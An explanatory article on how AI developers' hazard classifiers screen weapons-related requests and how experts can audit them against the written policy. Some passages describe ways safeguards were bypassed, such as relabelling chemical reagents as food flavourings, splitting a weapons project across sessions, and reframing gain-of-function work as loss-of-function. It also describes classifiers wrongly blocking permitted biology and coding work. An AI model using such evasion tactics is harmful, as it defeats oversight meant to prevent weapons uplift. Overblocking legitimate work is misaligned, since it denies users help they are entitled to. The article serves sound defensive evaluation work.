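# Auditing deployed hazard classifiers against expert readings of the written policy

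## The classifier, the written policy and the audit that compares them

A hazard classifier is an automated filter that an AI developer runs alongside a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It screens for requests and answers that could help someone make or use a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon. Each classifier is based on a hazard policy, the developer's written rules on which requests and answers in the dangerous domain to block and which to allow. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls the version it uses to train a classifier the classifier's constitution.

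A trained classifier's behaviour comes from its training examples, and it does not consult the written policy while it runs, so its verdicts can differ from the policy without anyone noticing. Auditors look for these differences by sampling exchanges, some that the classifier flagged and some that it passed. An exchange is a user's message and the model's answer, read in the context of the conversation. Domain experts judge each exchange under the written policy, and their judgement is the reference verdict. The auditors then measure how often the classifier's verdicts match the experts'.

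A classifier can do harm by missing a violating exchange, which may help someone build a weapon, or by wrongly flagging an acceptable one, which stops ordinary work. Wrongful flagging can happen on a large scale. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to block almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms among the everyday uses that a later update was meant to unblock.

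### What happens to an exchange

Some classifiers read only the user's message, some only the model's answer, and some the whole exchange. The choice matters because attackers exploit whatever the classifier can't see. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic researchers describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. The answer on its own looked harmless, and only someone who had also seen the request could tell what it was about. Anthropic therefore moved to classifiers that read the answer together with the request. (An expert who judges such an exchange needs the same context, or the comparison is unfair to the classifier.)

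The classifier produces a score, which the system compares with a threshold. An exchange that scores below the threshold passes. Above it, the system may refuse to answer, reroute the request to a weaker model, or add instructions that steer the answer. Fable 5, for example, reroutes biology questions to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes steering for suspected spam and malware. In offline review, a second set of classifiers goes over the traffic afterwards. These can be larger and slower, since no user is waiting for them. "Flagged" here covers exchanges that the system blocks, reroutes or sends for review.

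Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive, so developers chain a cheap one to a costly one. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 works like this:

1. As Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is a logit, a score on which zero means even odds that the exchange is harmful and higher means more likely.
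2. The system keeps a running average of the logit over successive tokens, so that one odd token does not set off the alarm.
3. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for this purpose. It produces a logit of its own.
4. The system combines the two scores and refuses the exchange if the result is too high:

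$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \cdot z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \cdot z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model already produces. For the open model Gemma 3, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model.

The probe's score still affects the final decision after the exchange goes to the second classifier, because the formula combines both scores. Suppose the probe gives +2 and the second classifier gives −3. The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, and with a final threshold of zero (an invented value, for illustration) the exchange passes. If the second classifier gives −2 instead, the combined score is +0.20 and the system refuses, although the more capable classifier on its own scored the exchange as harmless. An auditor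 needs both scores to explain why the system blocked a permitted exchange.

Anthropic ran this cascade in shadow deployment, meaning on real traffic but without acting on the verdicts, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second, better classifier, which released more than 99% of what it received. The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Only the probe evaluated the other 94.5% or so, so the cascade misses any violating exchange that the probe scores too low to escalate.

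Other systems are built similarly. According to the same researchers, OpenAI's start with a light topic filter that checks only whether the content concerns a dangerous field. Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Opus 5 also put a probe in front of a trained language model.

### How the rules become a threshold

Anthropic has published a fairly detailed outline of the policy for its cyber classifiers in a post on Fable 5's safeguards. The outline sorts uses into four categories. *Prohibited* uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of power and water systems, are far more useful to attackers than to defenders, and the classifier should block them all. *High-risk dual use* covers work that security professionals do every day but criminals also do, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. The classifier should block this too, until Anthropic has better ways to tell who is asking. *Low-risk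 dual use* includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects many of these requests to pass but still blocks a large fraction. *Benign* uses, such as debugging and patch management, should go through.

To turn rules like these into a classifier, Anthropic first uses a language model to generate synthetic training examples from the constitution. Each example is a harmful or harmless exchange with a label. This is the earliest point at which the classifier can diverge from the written rules, because the examples reflect one reading of them, and a rule that yields few examples will have little effect on training. Synthetic exchanges also don't look much like what people really type. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as future work, using training data that better represents production traffic.

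The labels can also introduce errors. In experiments with probes, the researchers replaced the labels from the synthetic data with graded scores from another classifier, trained earlier on the same kind of material, and found that performance was about the same. But such a probe learns to imitate a classifier that was itself trained on examples a model wrote from the rules. If the earlier classifier applies a rule wrongly, the probe will probably make the same mistake, and a test that compares the two will not reveal it.

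The classifier is then trained on the two sets of examples and learns whatever separates them. This may be the distinction in the policy or something correlated with it, such as technical vocabulary. There are signs of the second. The probe in these experiments flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also records that when the company retrained an earlier classifier on variations of known attacks, the share of questions it wrongly blocked in a set of graduate-level biology problems rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought this was probably because the new classifier blocked more general biology.

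The last step is setting the threshold, and the policy plays almost no role in it. For most of the classifiers in their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold at which the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Training determines which exchanges score highest, but the refusal rate was fixed in advance and would have been 0.1% under a policy twice or half as strict. Fixing the rate is a sensible way to compare classifiers with each other. But a score just above the threshold means only that the classifier ranks the exchange among the most suspicious one in a thousand. Somebody still has to read the exchange to determine whether it violates the policy.

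The developer sometimes departs from the harm line on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a *safety margin*, a band of requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It is unclear whether an audit should score a block inside the margin as an error. Anthropic's usage is slightly inconsistent. Its August post on biology counts requests in the margin as false positives, but its material on Claude Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and a block in the margin is, in a sense, intended. An auditor who scores against the written rules can count such a block as a disagreement wherever the rules permit the request, and note separately that the developer accepted it in advance.

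### The basic measures

Once experts have given their reference verdicts, every exchange falls into one of four cells. The numbers here are invented, except for the flag rate of 0.05%, which is Anthropic's.

| | Violates the policy | Permitted by the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| **Passed** | 400 | 999,100 | 999,500 |
| **Total** | 800 | 999,200 | 1,000,000 |

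The *flag rate* is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, 500 in a million, or 0.05%. *Prevalence* is the share of all traffic that violates the policy, 800 in a million, or 0.08%. *Precision* is the share of flagged exchanges that violate the policy, 400 out of 500, or 80%. *Recall* is the share of violating exchanges that the classifier flags, 400 out of 800, or 50%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of permitted exchanges that the classifier flags, 100 out of 999,200, or about 0.01%.

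People often confuse the false-positive rate with the complement of precision because both have the number of wrongly flagged exchanges as the numerator. The false-positive rate divides that number by all permitted exchanges, while the complement of precision divides it by all flagged exchanges. In the table, one flag in five is wrong, but only one permitted exchange in ten thousand is flagged.

Now take a second classifier on different traffic. It also flags 500 exchanges in a million, but only 20 of them violate the policy, and it misses 5 others. Its precision is 4%, its recall 80% and its false-positive rate 0.048%. The first classifier is usually right when it flags something and misses half of what it should catch. The second is nearly always wrong when it flags something and misses little. Their flag rates are identical. The relation between the measures makes the reason plain:

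$$\text{flag rate} = \text{recall} \times \text{prevalence} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{prevalence})$$

A published flag rate gives the left-hand side of the equation and leaves three unknowns on the right. Expert verdicts on the flagged exchanges would give precision. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed violations are among the 999,500 exchanges that passed, and only about one in 2,500 of those is a violation in the table. Estimating recall therefore takes a weighted sample of that traffic.

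### What the 0.05% measures

Cunningham and colleagues mostly call their 0.05% a flag rate or a refusal rate, which is accurate. But they also describe the new system as improving the false-positive rate, and they call the 0.1% setting on WildChat a "refusal rate" in one passage and a "false positive rate" in another. The two rates would be the same only if every flag were a mistake. That may be close to the truth on WildChat, where presumably few people ask about nerve agents, but it is an assumption, and the paper gives no expert verdicts on the December flags with which to test it for live traffic.

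As long as violations are rare, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the 0.05% flag rate, so at most about one permitted exchange in 2,000 would have been refused. This is useful to someone worried about ordinary users, but the flag rate doesn't give a lower bound on recall.

A fall in the flag rate is hard to interpret, because a classifier can flag less traffic either by becoming more accurate or by becoming less sensitive. The first generation of these classifiers, in 2025, flagged 0.38% of production traffic, and the drop to 0.05% could reflect a large gain in accuracy or a loss of sensitivity. The comparison also depends on the baseline, since an earlier two-stage cascade in the same paper flagged 0.036% in its first week, less than the system that replaced it.

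The August 2026 biology update makes this problem more pressing. Anthropic rewrote the constitution with feedback from experts inside and outside the company, made new training data from it, retrained the classifier, and reported that biology-related reroutings fell by about 85% in its tests. Presumably most of the eliminated reroutings involved harmless questions, given how broad the first version was. Anthropic also says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no figure for this, and readers cannot work one out from the number of reroutings.

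### Benchmarks, red-teaming and audits

Developers do test their classifiers in other ways, and it is easy to take the results for an audit.

One way to audit a classifier is to run it on a fixed set of questions and count how many it blocks. In May 2025 Anthropic did this with WMDP, a public set of questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge about weapons, and with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about laboratory virology. An item counted as blocked if either the question or a sampled answer triggered the classifiers. The release-candidate classifiers blocked 64.6% of WMDP, 72.3% of VCT, and 100% of the material from an internal uplift trial, an experiment on how much a model helps people plan an attack. Anthropic had not expected 100% on the two public sets because both leave out the questions closest to the threat it had in mind, since publishing those would spread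 dangerous information.

The 64.6% block rate therefore can't be read as recall. Calculating recall requires a verdict on whether each item violates Anthropic's policy, but the items come only with correct answers. Suppose experts read 1,000 such questions and find that 600 violate the policy, while the classifier blocks 646. It may have caught all 600 and wrongly blocked 46 others, a recall of 100%. It may also have blocked all 400 permitted questions and only 246 of the violating ones, a recall of 41%. Even with verdicts, the result would describe the benchmark's mix of questions, which nobody chose to resemble what users ask.

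In red-teaming, the developer pays skilled people to try to get past the safeguards and measures how long they take. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the January 2026 system. The researchers define this as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The result is good evidence of how well the system resists determined attackers but no evidence of its precision, since a classifier that blocked everything would have done better.

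A change that improves a classifier's red-teaming results can make its audit results worse. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The change was a success by the measure of red-teaming. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in wrong flags, which are the kind of error an audit would measure.

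Of Anthropic's recent documents, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, comes closest to an audit. One of its tests resembles a benchmark. Anthropic compiled examples for each category of harmful cyber activity, defined recall as the share that the classifiers flagged, and found nearly the same coverage as for Fable 5. Two other tests used real traffic. In the first, Anthropic sampled exchanges about finding vulnerabilities from those its monitoring probes had picked up. In the second, it took a general mixture of cyber-related traffic from two earlier models and picked out the purely defensive sessions, which the policy permits. On these, Opus 5's safeguards blocked significantly less than Fable 5's did.

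Real traffic and a verdict tied to the policy are most of what an audit needs, but a language model graded the exchanges, and the card mentions no expert check on its verdicts. Those verdicts are probably good enough for separating routine debugging from the rest. They are weaker evidence near the policy boundary, because a language model also wrote the classifier's training examples. If the grader and the classifier make the same error in applying the policy, they will agree on the exchanges where both are wrong.

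## What an expert reading of the policy is, and how a panel reaches one

To reach a reference verdict, a panel of experts applies one dated version of the hazard policy to one exchange. The panel finds that the exchange violates the policy, that the policy permits it, or that the policy is unclear. It also names the clause that supports its answer, to show that the verdict rests on the policy and not just on the experts' opinion about danger.

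### Text, drafters and harm

An expert who reads an exchange could be answering any of three questions: whether the policy's wording covers it, whether the people who drafted the policy meant to cover it, or whether the model's answer would help someone build a weapon. For most traffic, the answer to all three is no, but the answers could differ under a rule like this invented one: "Block advice on making a pathogen that infects humans spread more easily. Allow textbook biology."

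| Exchange | Does the wording cover it? | Did the drafters mean to cover it? | Would it help build a weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil asks why measles spreads more easily than flu | No | No | No |
| A teacher asks for a classroom game about "upgrading" an imaginary human virus | Arguably yes | No | No |
| A user asks for exactly what the rule forbids, and the model answers with confident nonsense | Yes | Yes | No |
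| A user asks how to make a crop disease spread faster | No | Probably, had they thought of it | Possibly |

The main reason to score the classifier against the policy's wording is that others can check the result. A second expert can read the cited clause and judge whether it fits. The drafters' intent is harder to check because only they know what it was, and they may have disagreed. It is also hard to check whether an answer would help build a weapon, because that depends on the user's existing knowledge and equipment, which are rarely clear from the exchange.

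Scoring on the policy's wording also helps the developer see what to repair. If the classifier passes the crop-disease request, it has followed the rule, and the rule is at fault. An auditor who scored on harm would record a classifier error, and the developer might retrain the classifier on a policy that still permits the request.

However, a classifier scored on the policy's wording can get full marks for enforcing a bad rule. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, give an example from content moderation at the technology company Cisco. Their first detailed definition of harassment excluded political criticism of public figures. When they applied it to HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, it left out 26 conversations that human annotators had labelled as harassment, including 23 on which all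 four annotators agreed. Seventeen of the 26 asked for made-up, defamatory claims about named politicians. A labeller who left them out may have been following the definition correctly. The definition was too narrow, and a score based on its wording would not have revealed this.

The wording may also refer to harm, in which case the expert has to assess harm, but only as far as the clause requires. For example, applying a rule against "meaningful help" towards a weapon requires judging how much an answer would help. This is one reason to put virologists and security engineers on the panel, as well as people who are good at reading rules.

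It makes sense to score the classifier on the policy's wording and have the experts record their views on the drafters' aim and on harm in separate fields, because merging these judgements loses information. In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), language models debate whether an answer breaks a policy. A judge model gives one to three points for conflict with the policy and one to three for practical danger, then adds them up. A total of four means "borderline". An answer that clearly breaks a rule but could hurt nobody scores 3 + 1, and a dangerous answer that no rule covers scores 1 + 3. Both are labelled borderline, although the developer may need to relax a rule in the first case and write a new one in the second.

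### When the wording runs out

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why written rules leave gaps. A rule that bans vehicles from a park, for example, plainly covers an ordinary car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this feature of general words their *open texture*. He argued that people who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully decided what they want in unforeseen cases. Whoever later rules on the toy car has to choose between quiet in the park and children's play, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

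If Hart is right, asking what the drafters meant will often not help with an unforeseen case, because they meant nothing in particular. In 1958, replying to an earlier version of Hart's argument, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that even apparently clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined local people who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the ban was probably not meant to cover trucks on pedestals. The classroom game in the table raises the same problem. A panel can allow for it by reading each clause in light of any purpose stated in the policy, without guessing at unstated ones.

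Hazard policies have a lot of open texture, meaning cases their wording doesn't settle, because the sciences they cover keep changing. It may be unclear whether a rule about "pathogens" covers a synthetic virus that infects only bacteria, or whether a rule about "exploits" covers a proof that a software flaw exists, with no working attack. If the policy doesn't settle a case, the classifier can't have got it wrong, so the panel needs to be able to return "unclear".

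The auditor then has to report how much the measured precision depends on the unclear cases. Suppose experts read 200 flagged exchanges and find that 120 violate the policy, 60 do not, and 20 are unclear. Precision is 60% if the unclear exchanges count as permitted and 70% if they count as violations. Leaving them out gives 67%, but that figure alone doesn't show that the policy left a tenth of the sample undecided.

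### The chikungunya grant request

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a request that the company's biology classifier blocked in May 2026. The case shows why it matters what a rule covers. A user wanted help writing a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The project aimed to alter the virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Work that gives an organism new or stronger properties, called gain-of-function research, can lead to better vaccines but can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

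Anthropic linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models from countries where Anthropic offers no service, but it still did not know what the research was for. The company wrote of the scientists in this case and four other cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm." According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic did not name them partly because it was uncertain about their aims.

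Suppose the policy has a content rule to block help with planning experiments that would make a human pathogen more transmissible or better at evading immunity. The panel can settle the case from the exchange alone. A virologist reads the plan, sees that the experiments would have either effect, and returns "violates". Neither the purpose of the research nor the military institute affects the verdict.

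Now suppose the policy has an intent rule that blocks help for people who are trying to develop a biological weapon. Two virologists might agree on every scientific detail and still vote differently because one is more suspicious of military institutes. Anthropic could not settle the question with a full investigation, so a panel that sees only one exchange is unlikely to settle it. The panel would have to return "unclear" for this request and for many other dual-use requests from competent scientists, and the auditor could not say whether the classifier was right to block them.

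A content rule also blocks a vaccine researcher who asks for the same help, a drawback for the drafters to weigh. Anthropic seems to have chosen a content rule for its classifier. It describes the classifier as blocking work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and considers it impossible to identify a user's intent reliably in highly technical dual-use fields. Other evidence about the user played a role later, when the combination of the content and the military institute led the company to open an investigation.

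Content rules still need careful wording. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days and the chikungunya research continued. Claude later helped edit research documents that described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function. A reader looking for the phrase "gain of function" might permit this, while a virologist would ask what the altered virus can do.

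The classifier let the work through in three of the report's other cases, which show that what a policy's wording covers can differ from what could cause harm. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The proposal was to delete a gene, which weakens the virus, in order to study how these viruses disable immune defences. The classifier did not block it because of this focus on weakening, although Anthropic points out that the knowledge is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the same function. The other two cases, on venoms and toxins, went through largely unimpeded "by design", because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from information about known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects.

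An expert scoring by harm might count all three cases as misses. One scoring by the policy's wording would probably count at least the venom and toxin cases as correct passes, and would note separately that the policy permits work that worries the developer. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, which changes its safeguards as a whole rather than correcting the classifier.

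Where a policy does refer to intent, the panel can record intent separately from content. Berlin and Swanda give each conversation two labels, one for an attempt to cause or obtain harm and one for harmful material. If a user asks for a defamatory message and the model refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. For the chikungunya request, a panel could label the content a violation and the intent "unclear", and the auditor could score the classifier on content alone.

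### Exchange, conversation or account

People can spread a harmful project over many requests that each look acceptable. Some of the clearest examples in Anthropic's report concern conventional weapons. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and split the work across sessions so that no single one revealed the full aim. A procurement manager in Moscow asked for help with price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane".

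The panel could judge a single exchange, a whole conversation or everything an account has done, and the choice can greatly change the classifier's measured recall. Suppose an account sends 40 requests in a month. Two of them violate a content rule, and the classifier flags both. The other 38 are ordinary laboratory questions that serve the same weapons project. If the panel judges each exchange, recall for this account is 2 out of 2, or 100%. If it judges the account and the auditor applies that verdict to every exchange, recall is 2 out of 40, or 5%. But a classifier that sees one conversation at a time could not have caught the other 38 without also blocking the same questions from everyone else.

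To score the classifier, the panel should see what the classifier could see, usually the exchange and the conversation leading up to it. Berlin and Swanda label whole conversations because attackers often build up to a harmful request gradually. The panel should also stop reading where the classifier stopped. If the user reveals a plan ten messages later, a panel that has read that far will think the classifier should obviously have flagged the earlier exchange.

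Judging accounts is a separate task from judging individual exchanges, and it has its own errors. One group that Anthropic caught developing software for a swarm of attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An auditor who notices a worrying pattern across an account should report it as a gap in account monitoring, without changing the verdicts on the individual exchanges.

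### How the panel works

The following procedure adapts practices from medical research and content moderation.

1. Readers study the full policy and practise on exchanges, some with settled verdicts and some ambiguous. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, give candidates exercises of this kind before they join a panel, mainly to check how carefully they reason. A summary of the policy is not enough. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, had a model judge advertisements under different versions of a policy. On financial claims, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum) was 0.83 with the full section that experts had written and 0.55 with a one-sentence definition.

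2. The auditor hides the classifier's verdict and score and mixes flagged exchanges with passed ones. Otherwise readers may defer to the classifier, or look for reasons to disagree with it. The exchange itself can give the verdict away, since a blocked answer may stop in mid-sentence or never appear. The auditor can add some passed exchanges with the answers cut short as decoys and discard the votes on them.

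3. At least two readers vote independently. Each one cites a clause, gives a short reason, and fills in the separate fields on the drafters' aim and on harm. Seeing other people's votes can change a verdict. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, researchers showed GPT-5.4 how physicians had split on 217 ambiguous cases, and the model changed its answer in 70 of them. It was not just following the crowd. In 77 of the 165 cases with a clear leading answer among the physicians, it chose a different one. People may react differently from a model, but a vote cast after seeing the others is no longer independent in either case.

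4. A reader who cannot decide votes "unclear" and gives the reason. If facts are missing or the subject is outside the reader's expertise, the auditor looks for more context or another reader. If the policy has no answer, "unclear" stands. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of records from patients with a blood cancer, two annotators could each abstain. If one did, a senior haematologist decided. If both did, the researchers dropped the question. That is reasonable when the aim is to test a medical system, but a policy audit should keep such cases, because they may show where the policy needs work.

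5. If the votes differ, the readers discuss the exchange or a senior reader decides. Goldfarb and colleagues have a senior expert settle most disagreements. When reasonable experts differ at a deep level, they refer the case to a larger group, and if that group cannot agree, they take a majority vote.

6. The auditor records the ruling together with the original votes, the clause, the version of the policy and any interpretation that the panel adopted. If the interpretation changes how a clause applies, the panel goes back to the earlier exchanges under that clause.

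### Majority vote and adjudication

Experts disagree often enough for the fifth step to matter. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In a study by Suleymanov and colleagues, three annotators labelled model answers under a published safety policy and reached a kappa of 0.786. Most of the answers came from deliberate attacks on models, which may have made violations easier to recognise. Doctors who grade retinal photographs for diabetic damage have reached kappas between 0.40 and 0.65 in earlier studies, despite having standard grading scales.

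The simplest way to resolve a split is to go with the majority. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers label data, this method assumes that annotators are equally reliable and make their errors at random, yet it is often hard to beat with more complex methods. If three readers each catch 80% of violations and their errors are independent, the majority catches about 90%, but it does no better than one reader when all three misread the same clause.

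The alternative is adjudication, in which readers discuss the case until they agree or a further expert decides. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on retinal photographs. Three retina specialists graded the images alone, then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached consensus. Measured against this consensus, individual specialists had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of their original grades caught 88.1%, and the remaining cases were identified only through discussion.

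The comparison necessarily favours adjudication because the consensus is the standard, so no other method could have scored higher. Some specialists may also have deferred to a confident colleague. But there is some evidence that the discussions corrected real mistakes. A separate group of three ophthalmologists graded the same images, and a specialist examined why their majority verdict sometimes differed from the consensus. The most common reasons were missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), at 36%, and marks left on the image by the camera, at 20%. A colleague can point out both on the screen. In a hazard audit, the equivalent might be one sentence in a long technical answer that turns an overview into instructions.

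While discussing the images during adjudication, the team also noticed that some specialists had graded swelling near the centre of the retina by counting deposits over a wider area than the protocol allowed. The team then reassessed the images. If two of three readers in an audit make a mistake of this kind, a majority vote will include it in the reference verdict.

The method also affected how good the researchers' software appeared to be. They tested whether sharper images helped it detect mild or worse disease, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated verdicts, but improved by only about 1% against the majority verdicts. An auditor with a noisy reference could likewise overlook a real improvement in a classifier.

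Adjudicating only the split votes won't catch cases where all the readers missed the same thing. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had annotators look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions, then sent 834 doubtful passages to adjudicators. In 389 of these, only a language model had marked an error. Medical experts judged that more than 80% of the 834 passages contained an error. An auditor should therefore send a random share of the unanimous verdicts to adjudication along with the split ones.

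The adjudicators in this study often disagreed too. Two medical experts judging the same passage gave the same verdict 81% of the time, but they found errors in nearly every passage, and two people guessing at the same rates would have agreed about 80% of the time. The researchers recruited these experts through an online platform, and a carefully trained panel might do better. Still, a single adjudicator's ruling on a borderline exchange is one person's opinion, so a second adjudicator should check at least some of these rulings.

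Discussion works best when someone has overlooked a fact. If the readers agree on the facts but differ over what a clause means, discussion may only show who is more persuasive. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), a study of group decisions, treats ambiguity and disagreement as separate problems with separate remedies. It also cites earlier research suggesting that participants need training in arguing effectively and collaborating. When readers disagree because the policy itself is unclear, the panel can record "unclear" and refer the clause to the drafters. Krause's specialists resolved many of their disagreements by defining the grades more precisely, but they were free to refine the scale as they went. A panel that did the same to a hazard policy would be writing new policy and then scoring the classifier against it.

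### Language models as readers

Expert panels are slow and expensive, while a language model can reread a long policy for every exchange. The best evidence that models could replace them comes from experiments Berlin and Swanda published in May 2026. They wrote three detailed constitutions, one each for harassment, non-violent crime and hate speech. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long and lists the elements that must all be present, the order in which to check them, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples.

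In one experiment, three human annotators and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) applied the same constitutions to 392 HarmBench conversations. The table shows the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each trio was not unanimous about harmful intent.

| Category | Three annotators | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
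| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For non-violent crime, this means about 118 split votes among the annotators and 33 among the models. For harassment, the difference is only about two conversations.

The researchers then examined the 91 cases in which most annotators disagreed with most models about intent. They concluded that annotators had often reacted to language that sounded harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the constitution's criteria. Annotators who relied on intuition could also flag too little. The constitution for non-violent crime explicitly covers piracy, but three of the four annotators did not flag a request for a free download of a copyrighted film. There were about 100 similar cases.

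The annotators also tended to file a conversation under a single category even when several applied. This makes the comparison less relevant to hazard audits, where a panel could judge one category at a time, as the models did. The annotators were also not specialists in a technical field, and the experiments did not cover weapons.

The other experiment used WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For each category, the researchers took 200 conversations that their system had marked as suspicious and 1,000 that it had not, and weighted the results to match real traffic. Six models labelled each conversation twice, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full constitution. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassment intent in 24.1 conversations per 1,000 with the short definition and 1.0 with the constitution. The largest improvement was between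 Opus 4.6 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, whose disagreements fell 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, still disagreed with Opus 4.6 in 5.9 per 1,000. It usually flagged too much, because it matched harmful keywords and did not apply the exclusions that followed.

These rates are low partly because most conversations are obviously harmless. The researchers put the base rate of harassment at 8.8 per 1,000. In the invented traffic of the earlier table, only 0.8 exchanges per 1,000 violate the hazard policy, so two models that disagreed on 1 exchange per 1,000 could disagree on every violation.

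Even with the constitutions, the three leading models disagreed 191 times on WildChat. The researchers checked a random sample by hand and found most cases ambiguous. The models cited different provisions of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. In one conversation, a user asked about building a botnet, a network of remotely controlled computers, on their own equipment "for learning" and making it as hard to detect as possible. Five of the six models found harmful intent, but Opus 4.6 did not. The chikungunya request raises the same difficulty, and a longer policy will not remove it unless the drafters specify how much suspicion to apply.

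OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two models built to label content under any policy the user supplies. OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The test is strict, since a model that was right 91% of the time on each of eight policies, for example, would score only 47% if its errors were independent. The models are also about a year old, and in Berlin and Swanda's later experiments the smaller one came close to much larger models in most comparisons.

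OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform its policy-reading models. An auditor who used one of these models as the reference for a better classifier would mark the classifier wrong in cases where it was right. OpenAI also warns that the models take a lot of time and computing power, but this matters less for an audit, which covers only a sample. A more serious problem is that the models' written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy. A simple program can check that a cited clause exists, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the verdict.

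A deeper objection is that readers can agree with each other and all be wrong. Suppose a policy forbids "detailed protocols", and three models all treat a list of materials without quantities as too vague to count. A specialist might see that choosing the materials was the one part a beginner could not have worked out, in which case the models would agree on every such exchange and be wrong every time. Goldfarb and colleagues similarly argue that agreement between models does not imply agreement with experts. In their tests on how AI systems report the news, a model that used standards drawn from expert interviews matched the experts better than a leading model without those standards on every measure of source quality. Their company, Forum AI, builds such systems, so they have an interest in this result. The result is compatible with Berlin and Swanda's, because they mainly measured whether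 readers agree with each other.

Experts can also share blind spots. Virologists may think a technique is harmless because they use it every week. Drawing the panel from several fields reduces this risk. So does using a model from a different developer than the classifier's, since related models tend to share biases.

For now, a model is more useful as an extra reader than as a replacement for the panel. In Cecil and Freedman's study, GPT-5 found many errors that the annotators had missed, but in 173 of the 834 doubtful passages the medical experts found something wrong and GPT-5 did not. After the experts have voted, an auditor could have a model read every exchange in the sample and send any disagreement to adjudication. The random check of unanimous verdicts should then include exchanges on which the model and the experts agree, because there is no other way to estimate how often both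 are wrong.

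## Sampling flagged and passed traffic

An expert panel can read a few thousand exchanges, but a popular model handles millions, so the auditor has to choose which ones the panel reads. Flagged exchanges are the obvious place to start, because there are few of them and a random sample is enough to estimate the classifier's precision.

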